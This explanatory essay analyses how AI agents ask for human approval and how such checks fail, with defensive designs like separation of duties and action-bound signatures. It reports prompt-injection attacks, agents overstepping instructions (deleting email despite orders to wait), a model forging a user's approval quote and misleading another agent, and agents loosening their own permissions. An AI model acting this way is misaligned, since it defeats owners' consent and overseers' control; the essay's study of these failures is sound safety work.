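In the simplest design, the model decides when to ask for confirmation. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, trains the model to follow it and includes it in the system message, the instructions that the model receives before the user's. Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025, worked this way. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted an extract from its instructions that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. In it, OpenAI told the model to ask before the last step of any task with "external side effects", such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before intermediate steps like adding an item to a cart.

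The model has to apply that rule to a page it may have misread. If a button labelled "Continue" places the order but the model expects another page, it won't ask for confirmation, because it doesn't know that it has reached the last step. The same mistake can therefore cause both the wrong action and the failure to ask about it. An agent that took "deal with the invoices" to mean "pay them" may assume the owner has already approved the payment. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, called confirmation prompts "probabilistic and fragile" because attackers could plant content that leads agents to skip them.

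In the other design, fixed code outside the model halts certain actions until a person answers, as when Chrome asks for confirmation before its agent opens a bank's website. This kind of rule doesn't depend on the model following it, but the code has to recognise the action. That is fairly easy when the agent calls a function named "send payment" but much harder when it clicks a point on the screen, so Chrome's list consists of whole sites, not buttons.

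In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a gate of this kind for agents that call functions. A program sits between the agent and its tools and applies the user's rules, which set categories such as spending or deleting to "allow", "ask" or "never". The program enforces the rules strictly, but a language model sorts the tools into categories from their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, sorting errors let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should not have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the first figure to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. The design still relies on a model's judgement, but a person can check how the model has sorted the tools before the agent starts work.

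Operator also had a cruder safeguard called watch mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode didn't require the model to recognise a risky action, but it could only establish that the user was present.

### How often models ask

According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model without safeguards made 13 errors on 100 tasks resembling ordinary use, such as purchases and email management. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmation prompts reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

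It tested the confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The measure was recall:

recall = (times the model asked when it should have) / (all the times it should have asked)

The average was 92%. OpenAI gave no figure for needless questions, and a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

At an 8% miss rate, an agent that takes 20 such actions in a week has about an 81% chance of skipping at least one confirmation question (1 − 0.92²⁰), assuming its misses are independent. Most skipped questions do no harm because the action was right anyway, but the user isn't alerted when it was wrong.

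In May 2025, when OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its o3 model, the score rose to 94%, with 100% on the financial transactions in the test set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations. The card doesn't define these scores, but they are presumably also the share of necessary confirmations that the model asked for. GPT-5.2 also scored 0.94 on general confirmations, so that score had not improved over several versions. OpenAI lets developers who build on its models customise the confirmation policy, so the same model may ask for confirmation less often in another company's product.

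OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures how often tasks ended in bad outcomes, rather than how often the models asked questions. OpenAI gave the models tasks in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and files or contacts that were easy to confuse. Every task could be completed safely. The table gives the percentage of misaligned outcomes with and without the confirmation policy, which is on by default.

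| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised external messages | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Data leaks | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Destructive actions | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy cut unauthorised transactions by the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by four-fifths. Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, and adding the policy helped Astra only a little. The policy had no measurable effect on Astra's data leaks, perhaps because the model doesn't classify a leak as a step that needs confirmation. OpenAI made these tasks hard on purpose, so 3% is not the rate to expect in everyday use. The figures also don't show whether Astra shows confirmation prompts more or less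 often than Operator did. OpenAI released a newer model in November, with its own *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### Attacks on Claude in the browser

Anthropic has mainly published a different number, the share of prompt injection attacks that succeed. When it began a pilot of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported tests of 123 attacks in 29 scenarios. Without mitigations, 23.6% succeeded (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In one successful attack, a malicious email claimed that messages needed to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Mitigations lowered the rate to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate". Both rates come from the mode in which the extension acts without human approval, so they show what share of attacks users would have had to stop at a confirmation prompt.

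The newer figures are far lower. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the original test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without additional safeguards, and Anthropic retired that test. In a harder test that used attacks from professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. Anthropic then added scanners for planted text and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic's help pages also list a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, but it comes from another internal test, so the numbers don't form a single trend.

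Because of these results, Anthropic stopped asking users about every action by default. Claude in Chrome now automatically approves actions that it judges safe, which covers most of the prompts users would otherwise answer. Users who prefer to approve these actions themselves have to change a setting.

None of these percentages covers an agent that oversteps when nobody is attacking it.

### An agent that did not wait

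On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting messages anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, so she ran to the computer where it was working. The SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her account.

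The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent condenses what it has read when a task grows too long. Her instruction to wait was apparently lost when the agent did this. The agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible but wrong explanation of its own actions.

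Yue had told the agent plainly to check with her, as the help pages of agent products tend to advise. But her instruction was only text in the conversation, and no code blocked deletions until she approved them. Her order to stop was also only text, so the agent could ignore it too. A stop button that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would not have depended on the agent's compliance.

### The study that found one run in five out of bounds

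Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents go beyond their users' instructions, as happened in Yue's case. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks.

An authorisation contract (I, C, O) describes each task. I is the user's instruction, C lists the criteria for completing the task, and O lists the actions that count as exceeding the instruction. For instance, if a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, posting a reply from the user's account belongs to O, even if the agent also finds the right fix. A run is out of authorisation if the agent takes at least one action in O, whether or not harm follows.

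The test environment didn't block those actions, because the researchers were testing whether the agent would refrain by itself. Every task could be finished legitimately. A simulated user replied only when the agent contacted it, accepting proposals within the instruction and refusing those outside it. The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the records, and its verdicts on authorisation matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

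Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made no overall difference. On matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Developers have trained models extensively to resist prompt injection, which may explain the gap.

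Agents overstepped in 14% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. After adjusting for model, harness, effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs where the agent consulted the user. A model that detects a boundary is probably more likely both to ask about it and to stay within it, so asking may not be the cause of the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user most often, in 45.6% of its runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in only 8.3%, the lowest share of the four models.

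The 19.2% rate does not describe everyday use. The tasks come from situations that had already tempted agents to overstep, and most are variations the researchers generated from the original cases. The agents also worked mainly through files and function calls rather than a screen. But the count includes only the actions in O, so it misses any other overstepping.

The most worrying result for confirmation prompts is that agents overstepped in 14% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated user, even though that user was always available, never got tired and refused every out-of-scope proposal. This can happen because an agent can ask about one action and take another without asking.

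### How people respond to repeated questions

Real users are less dependable, although research on browser warnings is more encouraging than its reputation suggests. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's 2013 study covered more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings, so people evidently do heed some warnings. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings and 70% of Chrome's. Differences in design, and in how often users saw each warning, probably explain some of that gap.

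People pay less attention to prompts they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and kept falling with further repetition. This happens even when people haven't decided to be careless. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

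People can also give in to a request they have already refused. In September 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor rejected the first requests but eventually accepted one. An agent that keeps proposing a rejected payment could similarly wear down its user, without anyone intending it, unless the product limits repeated requests.

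The largest body of data on how people answer agents' prompts comes from programmers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve without looking. Judging how careful they are would require knowing how many of the bad requests they refused. Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 also showed that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among experienced users this rose above 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had apparently stopped answering prompts and started watching the work instead, which is reasonable when the user can read and undo the program's output, but may work less well for a bookkeeper whose agent can use a bank account.

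### Supervising an agent for a simulated day

Yan's study is closer to the case of the firm's owner because it recruited people who did not work in software. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group did so only for the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), and then approved or denied the actions that fell under "ask". The table shows the percentage of people who approved each unrequested action when the assistant asked.

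| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked when a model flagged it | Asked under their own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88 | 84 | 100 |
| Read private messages | 35 | 43 | 74 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35 | 41 | 65 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35 | 50 | 61 |
| Delete an old work timesheet for good | 35 | 36 | 59 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32 | 39 | 61 |
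| Post publicly about the trip | 21 | 30 | 48 |
| All seven | 40 | 46 | 67 |

People approved four in ten of the unrequested actions, even though they had just been asked directly about each one in plain language. Yan defined overreach by the task, not by what each participant wanted, so some people surely did want the actions they approved. Nearly everyone seems to have thought that calling the airport was a good idea, for example. A third of participants also let the assistant read their private messages, which is harder to explain.

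Although the rules were meant to help, the third group blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the first, by about 20 percentage points, even as prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person. The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then mostly said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The percentages in the last column leave out those who chose "never", who were probably the more cautious participants, but the 20-point difference includes everyone.

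Yan didn't determine why people became more permissive. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported similar control over the assistant, so the participants who blocked least apparently didn't sense a problem.

This was a simulation without real money or messages. It took about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after months of prompts. Yan also assigned some late participants only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random.

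### Whether fewer prompts would be safer

A prompt stops a wrong action only if the product asks and the person refuses, so the share of wrong actions stopped is c·q, where c is the probability that the product asks and q is the probability that the person refuses when asked. If c is 94%, GPT-5.5's general score, and q is 60%, the figure from Yan's first group, prompts stop about 56% of wrong actions. This is only a rough illustration because the two figures come from unrelated tests, but it suggests there is more to gain from improving people's answers than from making the model ask slightly more reliably.

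The argument against frequent prompts is that asking more often raises c a little and lowers q a lot. If nearly every request is harmless, people learn to say yes without reading. Some get annoyed and switch the prompts off, which takes c to zero. Frequent prompts can also shift blame to the user, because the record shows that she approved the payment even if she barely looked at the prompt.

Yan's results, the best evidence on this point, give no sign that having fewer prompts makes people more careful. The people who answered all 18 prompts blocked the largest share of unrequested actions, 60%. A second group blocked 54%, even though a model had removed eight harmless prompts and most of those left deserved a refusal. With groups of this size, the difference could be due to chance. The first group needed only 22 seconds more in total than the second, and still approved 94% of the necessary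 actions.

Both sides may be right, but over different lengths of time. Eleven minutes is too short for the fatigue critics have in mind, and the Claude Code data suggest that people switch prompts off as they gain experience. I think the evidence supports cutting prompts to keep people from switching them all off, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that people who see fewer prompts will judge each one better.

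Products are starting to combine the approaches. OpenAI introduced its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Custom Rules, which the user sets, and a separate check before the agent acts. Yan's results suggest that such rules help only when users commit to a decision in advance. The 16 "never" rules in the study blocked 31 unrequested actions without asking the user again, while the "ask" rules mostly led to prompts that users approved.

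### Irreversible actions, undo and sandboxes

A product could also ask for confirmation only before actions that can't be reversed. Operator's instructions partly followed this approach by letting the model fill a cart without asking. But users can only reverse an action if they notice it. The misdated medication reminder would have taken seconds to correct if the user had noticed it before she missed a dose. Disclosure is also a problem, because an agent may pass on private messages in a single step that looks harmless, and this can't be undone.

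Zhang and colleagues also found that 36.6% of the overstepping they recorded came from tasks in which it did no direct harm to safety or privacy. A product that asked for confirmation only before dangerous actions would let all of this through. Users may still mind, as the owner might if her agent archived a supplier's emails when she had asked only for a summary.

Undo suits these smaller intrusions better than a prompt does. If deleted messages stay in a bin for a month, the owner can later review a list of the agent's changes and restore what she wants. Judging what the agent did is easier than judging what it proposes to do. The agent must not be able to edit the list or empty the bin. A bank transfer usually can't be undone, so it still needs a prompt beforehand.

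In a sandbox, the agent can work on a copy and ask once, at the end, whether to apply the changes. The owner could then review ten draft payments next to their invoices instead of answering ten prompts during the day. She might still skim the list. A sandbox also can't help with a task that has to change something outside it at every step.

Testing an agent in a sandbox before giving it real access is a weaker safeguard. Yue's agent behaved well on a test inbox for weeks, then failed on a larger one. Her task called only for suggestions, though, so an agent that could read her mail but not delete it could have finished it.

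## Agents that can reach their own approval settings

A confirmation prompt is software, and it often runs on the same computer as the agent. Kodathala and colleagues break an approval into three parts: a prompt shows the person what the agent proposes, the person answers, and a check decides whether the action may run. Most products also keep rules about which actions need approval. If an agent can alter any of these, it can supply an approval meant to come from a person or remove the need for one, which is called self-approval.

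Suppose the owner of the small firm has told her agent to ask before every payment, and the product saves this rule in a settings file in her home folder. The agent runs under her account because it needs her documents. Her account can edit the settings file, so the agent can too, and the rule holds only if the agent doesn't change it.

### The parts an agent may be able to change

Many agents ask for approval in the same chat where they take instructions, so anyone who can write in that chat may be able to answer. Kodathala and colleagues cite two more cases from *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week study of attacks on agents. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but the stranger who had requested the reset gave both answers. In the other, a stranger used the owner's display name, and the agent deleted its own configuration files and reassigned administrative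 access.

An agent may also be able to reach the code that accepts the user's answer to an approval prompt. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that when a product pauses an agent on the user's own machine, the approval that restarts it is only a signal from other code on that machine. Another program with the same rights may be able to send that signal. They acknowledge that sandboxes and restricted permissions often prevent this, but consider them a weak basis for security because a capable agent may find a gap in them.

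The rules about what needs approval are the easiest part to overlook, partly because users loosen them for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. Users made these changes themselves, but an attacker who steers the agent benefits just as much.

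GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a security flaw in 2025 because it could edit project files without asking, including one with a setting that turned approvals off, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity and lists no known attacks. Microsoft fixed it on 12 August 2025 in Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12, which customers had to install. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2009 with User Account Control in the test version of Windows 7.

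### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results from monitoring the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), the model got around a restriction to finish a user's task. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model satisfied the check with a quotation the user had never written. In another, it tried to get a code review posted under the user's name and falsely told a second agent that the user had written it. Claude Code's automatic approval system blocked that attempt. Even more rarely, the model prepared to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, although its own were on.

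Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own in these cases. The rate is low, but an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one long task. At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million completions a day could see up to 100 such events daily, and automated monitoring may miss others.

In a test closer to everyday computer use, described in the same system card, Anthropic gave its models tasks that began at a login screen, but no credentials. All the production Claude models tried to obtain or guess credentials in every run, and in about 20% of runs the new model tried something more drastic. Anthropic had noticed during training that some computer-use exercises rewarded this behaviour, and the models had learned to treat the login screen, a request for authorisation, as part of the task. Anthropic then audited all of these exercises, found that about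 half rewarded or allowed some kind of cheating, and removed those from future training runs for the time being.

Newer models don't always do worse. On Anthropic's automated tests, the new model was less willing to bypass human approval than its predecessor, Mythos 5, though slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take excessive access or circumvent controls. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly got past the limits of their environment and reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents with that model involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude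 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Developers who build their own agents usually start from a runtime, the software that connects a model to its tools and can pause it for approval. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of approvals in ten runtimes. They cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running.

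They tested nine runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google ADK, each in an isolated environment. A scripted stand-in replaced the model, so the results depend only on the runtime's own code. They assessed the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its code. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval mechanism, and two others have two each, which the researchers assessed separately. They excluded Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which are proprietary, and did not run the test procedures they had written for them.

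The table covers only results that the researchers observed directly. It leaves out 32 judgements that they made from code or documentation.

| Property | Mechanisms measured | Held | Held in part | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action that runs is the one approved | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| One approval permits one execution | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The runtime limits repeated requests | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

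In the four frameworks that failed the first test, the action could change after it was approved and before it ran. The owner might approve a payment of $200 to her supplier, and the agent could then pay a different amount to someone else. One framework still had a publicly known problem of this kind in its latest release. The OpenAI Agents SDK, by contrast, stops if the details of the action no longer match what was approved.

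The five results on single use are partial because these runtimes record an approval's use in the saved state of the agent's run. If a developer restores an earlier state, perhaps after a crash, the same approval can permit the action again, and the supplier may get paid twice. The two mechanisms that passed require a new approval for every action.

None of the seven runtimes tested limited repeated approval requests within a run. In five of them, a single model response created 20 pending approvals. These runtimes leave it to developers to prevent an agent from wearing down its user with requests, the way the attacker wore down Uber's contractor.

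The researchers concluded that no runtime produces an approval record that a third party could verify. They based this on reading the runtimes' programming interfaces, not on an experiment. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned yes-or-no values. If the owner later disputes a payment, the stored value shows that the system counted it as approved, but not whether the owner or the agent approved it.

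The audit describes what each runtime does by default. A developer can close several of these gaps by giving each approval an expiry date and a unique number, and by letting only a trusted service restart a paused agent. Because the audit used a scripted model, its results don't show how often a real model would exploit a gap. The experiment with Circle's wallets is better evidence of that, though it covers only one product. In that experiment, nine of ten models raised their own spending cap at least once.

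### Approval by another model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model allows or blocks most of the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Anthropic made this mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Reading files and editing them inside the current project need no review, because reading changes nothing and a programmer can undo the edits. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, a second stage reasons about it and may allow it.

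The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and planted text can't reach it directly, as with Google's critic in Chrome. The default rules also require the classifier to block changes to the agent's own permission settings, and auto mode ignores any user's rule that would let arbitrary code run without review. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user.

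Anthropic published these error rates, in percent:

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Missed an action beyond what the user wanted (52 real actions) | 6.6 | 17 |
| Missed a data leak (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying, but it also causes more misses. The 17% figure matters most for self-approval, but it represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

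In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something in the conversation as consent. For example, when a user had asked the agent to tidy up some work, the classifier treated the request as permission for a destructive step that the user had not mentioned. This is the same problem as with "deal with the invoices", one step later. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

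In the later comparison, the classifier did far better than people. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task, and partway through replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is evidence of fatigue, which Yan's 11-minute study was too short to detect.

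The testers were working on other people's code in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than the owner of a bank account. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. But its figures from real use suggest the same habit. Users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People may pay more attention to plans because they see fewer of them, or because plans are easier to understand than commands. They may also disagree with plans more often.

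Deliberate attacks are harder to stop than mistakes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7%. In a separate evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even without such checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of that result. A similar feature in OpenAI's Codex had a larger effect, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that feature.

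### Whether a second model is a separate party

Even if the classifier in auto mode reviews actions well, it may not be independent of the agent. It has different information from the agent, which helps, but at its launch it was also a Claude model. Models from one company share much of their training and may therefore share blind spots. The two miss rates in the table are consistent with this. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real actions, which were mistakes Claude had made or attempted, compared with 5.7% of the artificial leaks. However, the difference may also be because the real cases were more ambiguous.

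Models may also be lenient when reviewing work by related models. Anthropic tested for this bias and found that Mythos 5.1 graded records of agents' work slightly more generously when told that Claude had produced them. A reviewer from another company would avoid some of these problems, but it could still make the same mistake if it saw the same misleading description. Kodathala and colleagues found that what 15 models approved depended heavily on who had written the text they were shown.

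The agent may also be able to bypass the reviewer. Claude Code ordinarily runs on the user's computer, so the agent may be able to access the code that acts on the classifier's verdict even if it can't access the classifier itself. During one classifier outage, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 prepared a workaround for future outages.

Even a more accurate classifier would lack the owner's authority. It can only infer what she wants from what she has typed. If a bank requires the account holder to approve a payment, a model's approval doesn't meet the requirement, even if the model would catch more fraud than she would. Auto mode is therefore better understood as a filter that stops many bad actions than as a replacement for consent. Anthropic also leaves some decisions to people. It recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems, and it designed the classifier never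 to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### Separation of duties

Organisations faced a version of this problem long before they had agents, because employees can also approve their own requests. The usual remedy is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In an accounts department, the clerk who enters an invoice can't release the payment. In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson made this a principle of computer security. Their most basic rule was that a person who creates or certifies a procedure for handling data may not also carry it out. Applied to agents, this means that an agent may not write the permissions it works under.

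The simplest way to enforce this is to put the settings where the agent can't change them. An administrator's account owns the file, and the agent's account can read it but not edit it. This would have protected the rule in the owner's home folder, and it doesn't require a model to recognise a suspicious edit.

A company's administrators can set Claude Code's policy for all employees. They can choose the default mode, turn auto mode off and add actions that it must always block, even if an employee requests them. According to Anthropic's documentation, fixed rules to block an action or ask the user apply before the classifier sees the action, so the classifier can't override them. How strict the policy is depends on the administrator. Garner Health, a US company, used the same controls to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

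Software teams also separate the author of a change from its approver. On GitHub, the programmer who proposes a change can't approve it, and a team can require a colleague's approval before the change takes effect. If an agent's approval settings are stored with the rest of the code, changing them requires a colleague's approval too. The agent can then propose to loosen its own permissions, but it can't make the change alone.

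All these arrangements compare accounts, because a computer can't directly compare people. If an agent uses its owner's account, the system treats them as one person. Suppose a colleague proposes a change and the owner's agent approves it from her logged-in browser. The record shows that the colleague wrote the change and the owner reviewed it, but she may never have seen it. Fable 5.1's attempt to get a review posted under a user's name would have produced the same kind of record.

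The problem can get worse when the agent also has its own account, because it can write a change under its own name and approve it under its owner's. This satisfies the rule against approving one's own work, even though no person took part. A separate account for the agent therefore helps only if the agent can't also use its owner's. The rule can also be satisfied without a person when two colleagues' agents review each other's work.

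Protected settings have a similar weakness on a personal computer, where the user is often also the administrator. An agent running with the user's everyday rights still can't edit a protected file directly. On Windows, the prompt for administrator rights normally appears on the secure desktop, which the agent can't access. But many products store their settings in the user's own folders, which don't have this protection.

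The owner of a small firm may have nobody to share the duties with, but her bank may let her require a second signatory, such as her accountant, for payments above a certain amount. Her agent could then prepare a large payment and approve it in her name, but the bank would hold the money until the accountant agreed. This works as long as the accountant checks the payment herself instead of leaving it to her own agent.

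## Approvals tied to one exact action

An accountant who releases a large payment needs to know that the bank will make the payment she reviewed. If the bank records only that she approved a payment, someone could change the payee between her approval and the transfer. European payment rules guard against this through dynamic linking, which makes an approval code valid for only one amount and one payee.

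### What European banks have to link

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks to check a customer's identity with at least two kinds of proof before most online payments. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working. The bank must also protect the displayed details from tampering throughout the process.

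The six-digit code from an authenticator app doesn't meet this requirement on its own, because it depends only on a secret and the time. Anyone who has the code can use it for any payment until it expires. A linked code could be HMAC(K, payee ‖ amount ‖ n), where K is a secret key and n is a number the bank uses only once. The code for paying $200 to a supplier would then not work for paying $2,000 or for paying someone else. The rules don't prescribe this or any other method. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has said that the customer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

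Linking covers only part of what the owner of the small firm might care about. The code doesn't have to cover the invoice number or the reason for the payment. If she approves ten payments as a batch, the code must match the total and the payees, but the rules don't require it to match each payee's share.

Banks may also skip the identity check for some payments, such as those of up to €30 (within limits on how many she makes) or those to payees on a list she has approved. She must pass the full check to add a payee to that list, but payments to listed payees can then skip it whatever the amount. An agent in her logged-in browser might therefore pay a listed supplier ten times too much without the bank asking her for a code, unless the bank's fraud monitoring flags the payment.

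### What the person sees, what she signs and what runs

Kodathala and colleagues apply the linking idea to agents. They point out that an approval can fail in what the owner sees, what her device signs, or what the system then executes. She may read a false description of a payment. She may read a true one but sign something general enough to cover other payments too. Or she may sign the right thing, and the software may let the agent change the details before the payment runs, as four runtimes in the researchers' audit did.

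Two remedies cover these failures. Action binding makes an approval valid only for the exact action approved, including its recipient, amount and other details. With trusted rendering, trusted code rather than the agent writes the description that the approver reads. Each is weak without the other. For example, with binding alone, the agent could write a misleading description of a payment, and the bank would carry out exactly the payment the approver was tricked into approving.

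### How Agent Step-Up works

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up to test these remedies. It puts a gateway, running on a separate computer, between the agent and the services the agent can affect. The gateway holds the credentials for those services, so the agent has to send its requests through the gateway.

Suppose the agent tries to pay the supplier $200. It sends the gateway a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments, here the payee and the amount. The gateway converts the call into a standard description, Δ, which records the function, the kind of effect, every argument, every recipient or account, who is making the request and when it expires. Δ leaves out any explanation the agent adds in ordinary language. The gateway also puts values such as file paths and email addresses in a consistent format, so that trivial differences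 in spelling don't produce different descriptions. It rejects any argument the function isn't supposed to have.

Next, the gateway computes the description's SHA-256 hash, or digest, h = H(Δ). Changing the amount by a cent gives a completely different h, and nobody knows how to find two descriptions with the same h.

The gateway then follows a policy to allow the action, refuse it or send it to the owner for approval. If approval is needed, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number. The owner opens the approval page on her phone, where the gateway's own code draws a card from Δ. The card lists every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible and flags very long values. The agent's explanation, if included, appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

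If she agrees, her passkey signs a challenge. In an ordinary login the challenge is a random value, but here it is

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g),

where tag identifies the type of message, id is the reference number, n is a number used once, and g is the digest of any standing permission she gives at the same time. Since c depends on h, her signature applies to this payment and no other. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.

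When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the action it stored. The agent doesn't need to send the details again, but if it does and they produce a different digest, the gateway refuses to run anything.

The researchers proved the main security properties with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. An approval never permits more than one execution. The proof that only approved actions run depends on three assumptions: the owner decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, nobody else can register the first passkey in her name, and the approval page shows the card that matches the challenge. The third is necessary because a passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so the receipt proves which action her passkey signed but not what was on her screen.

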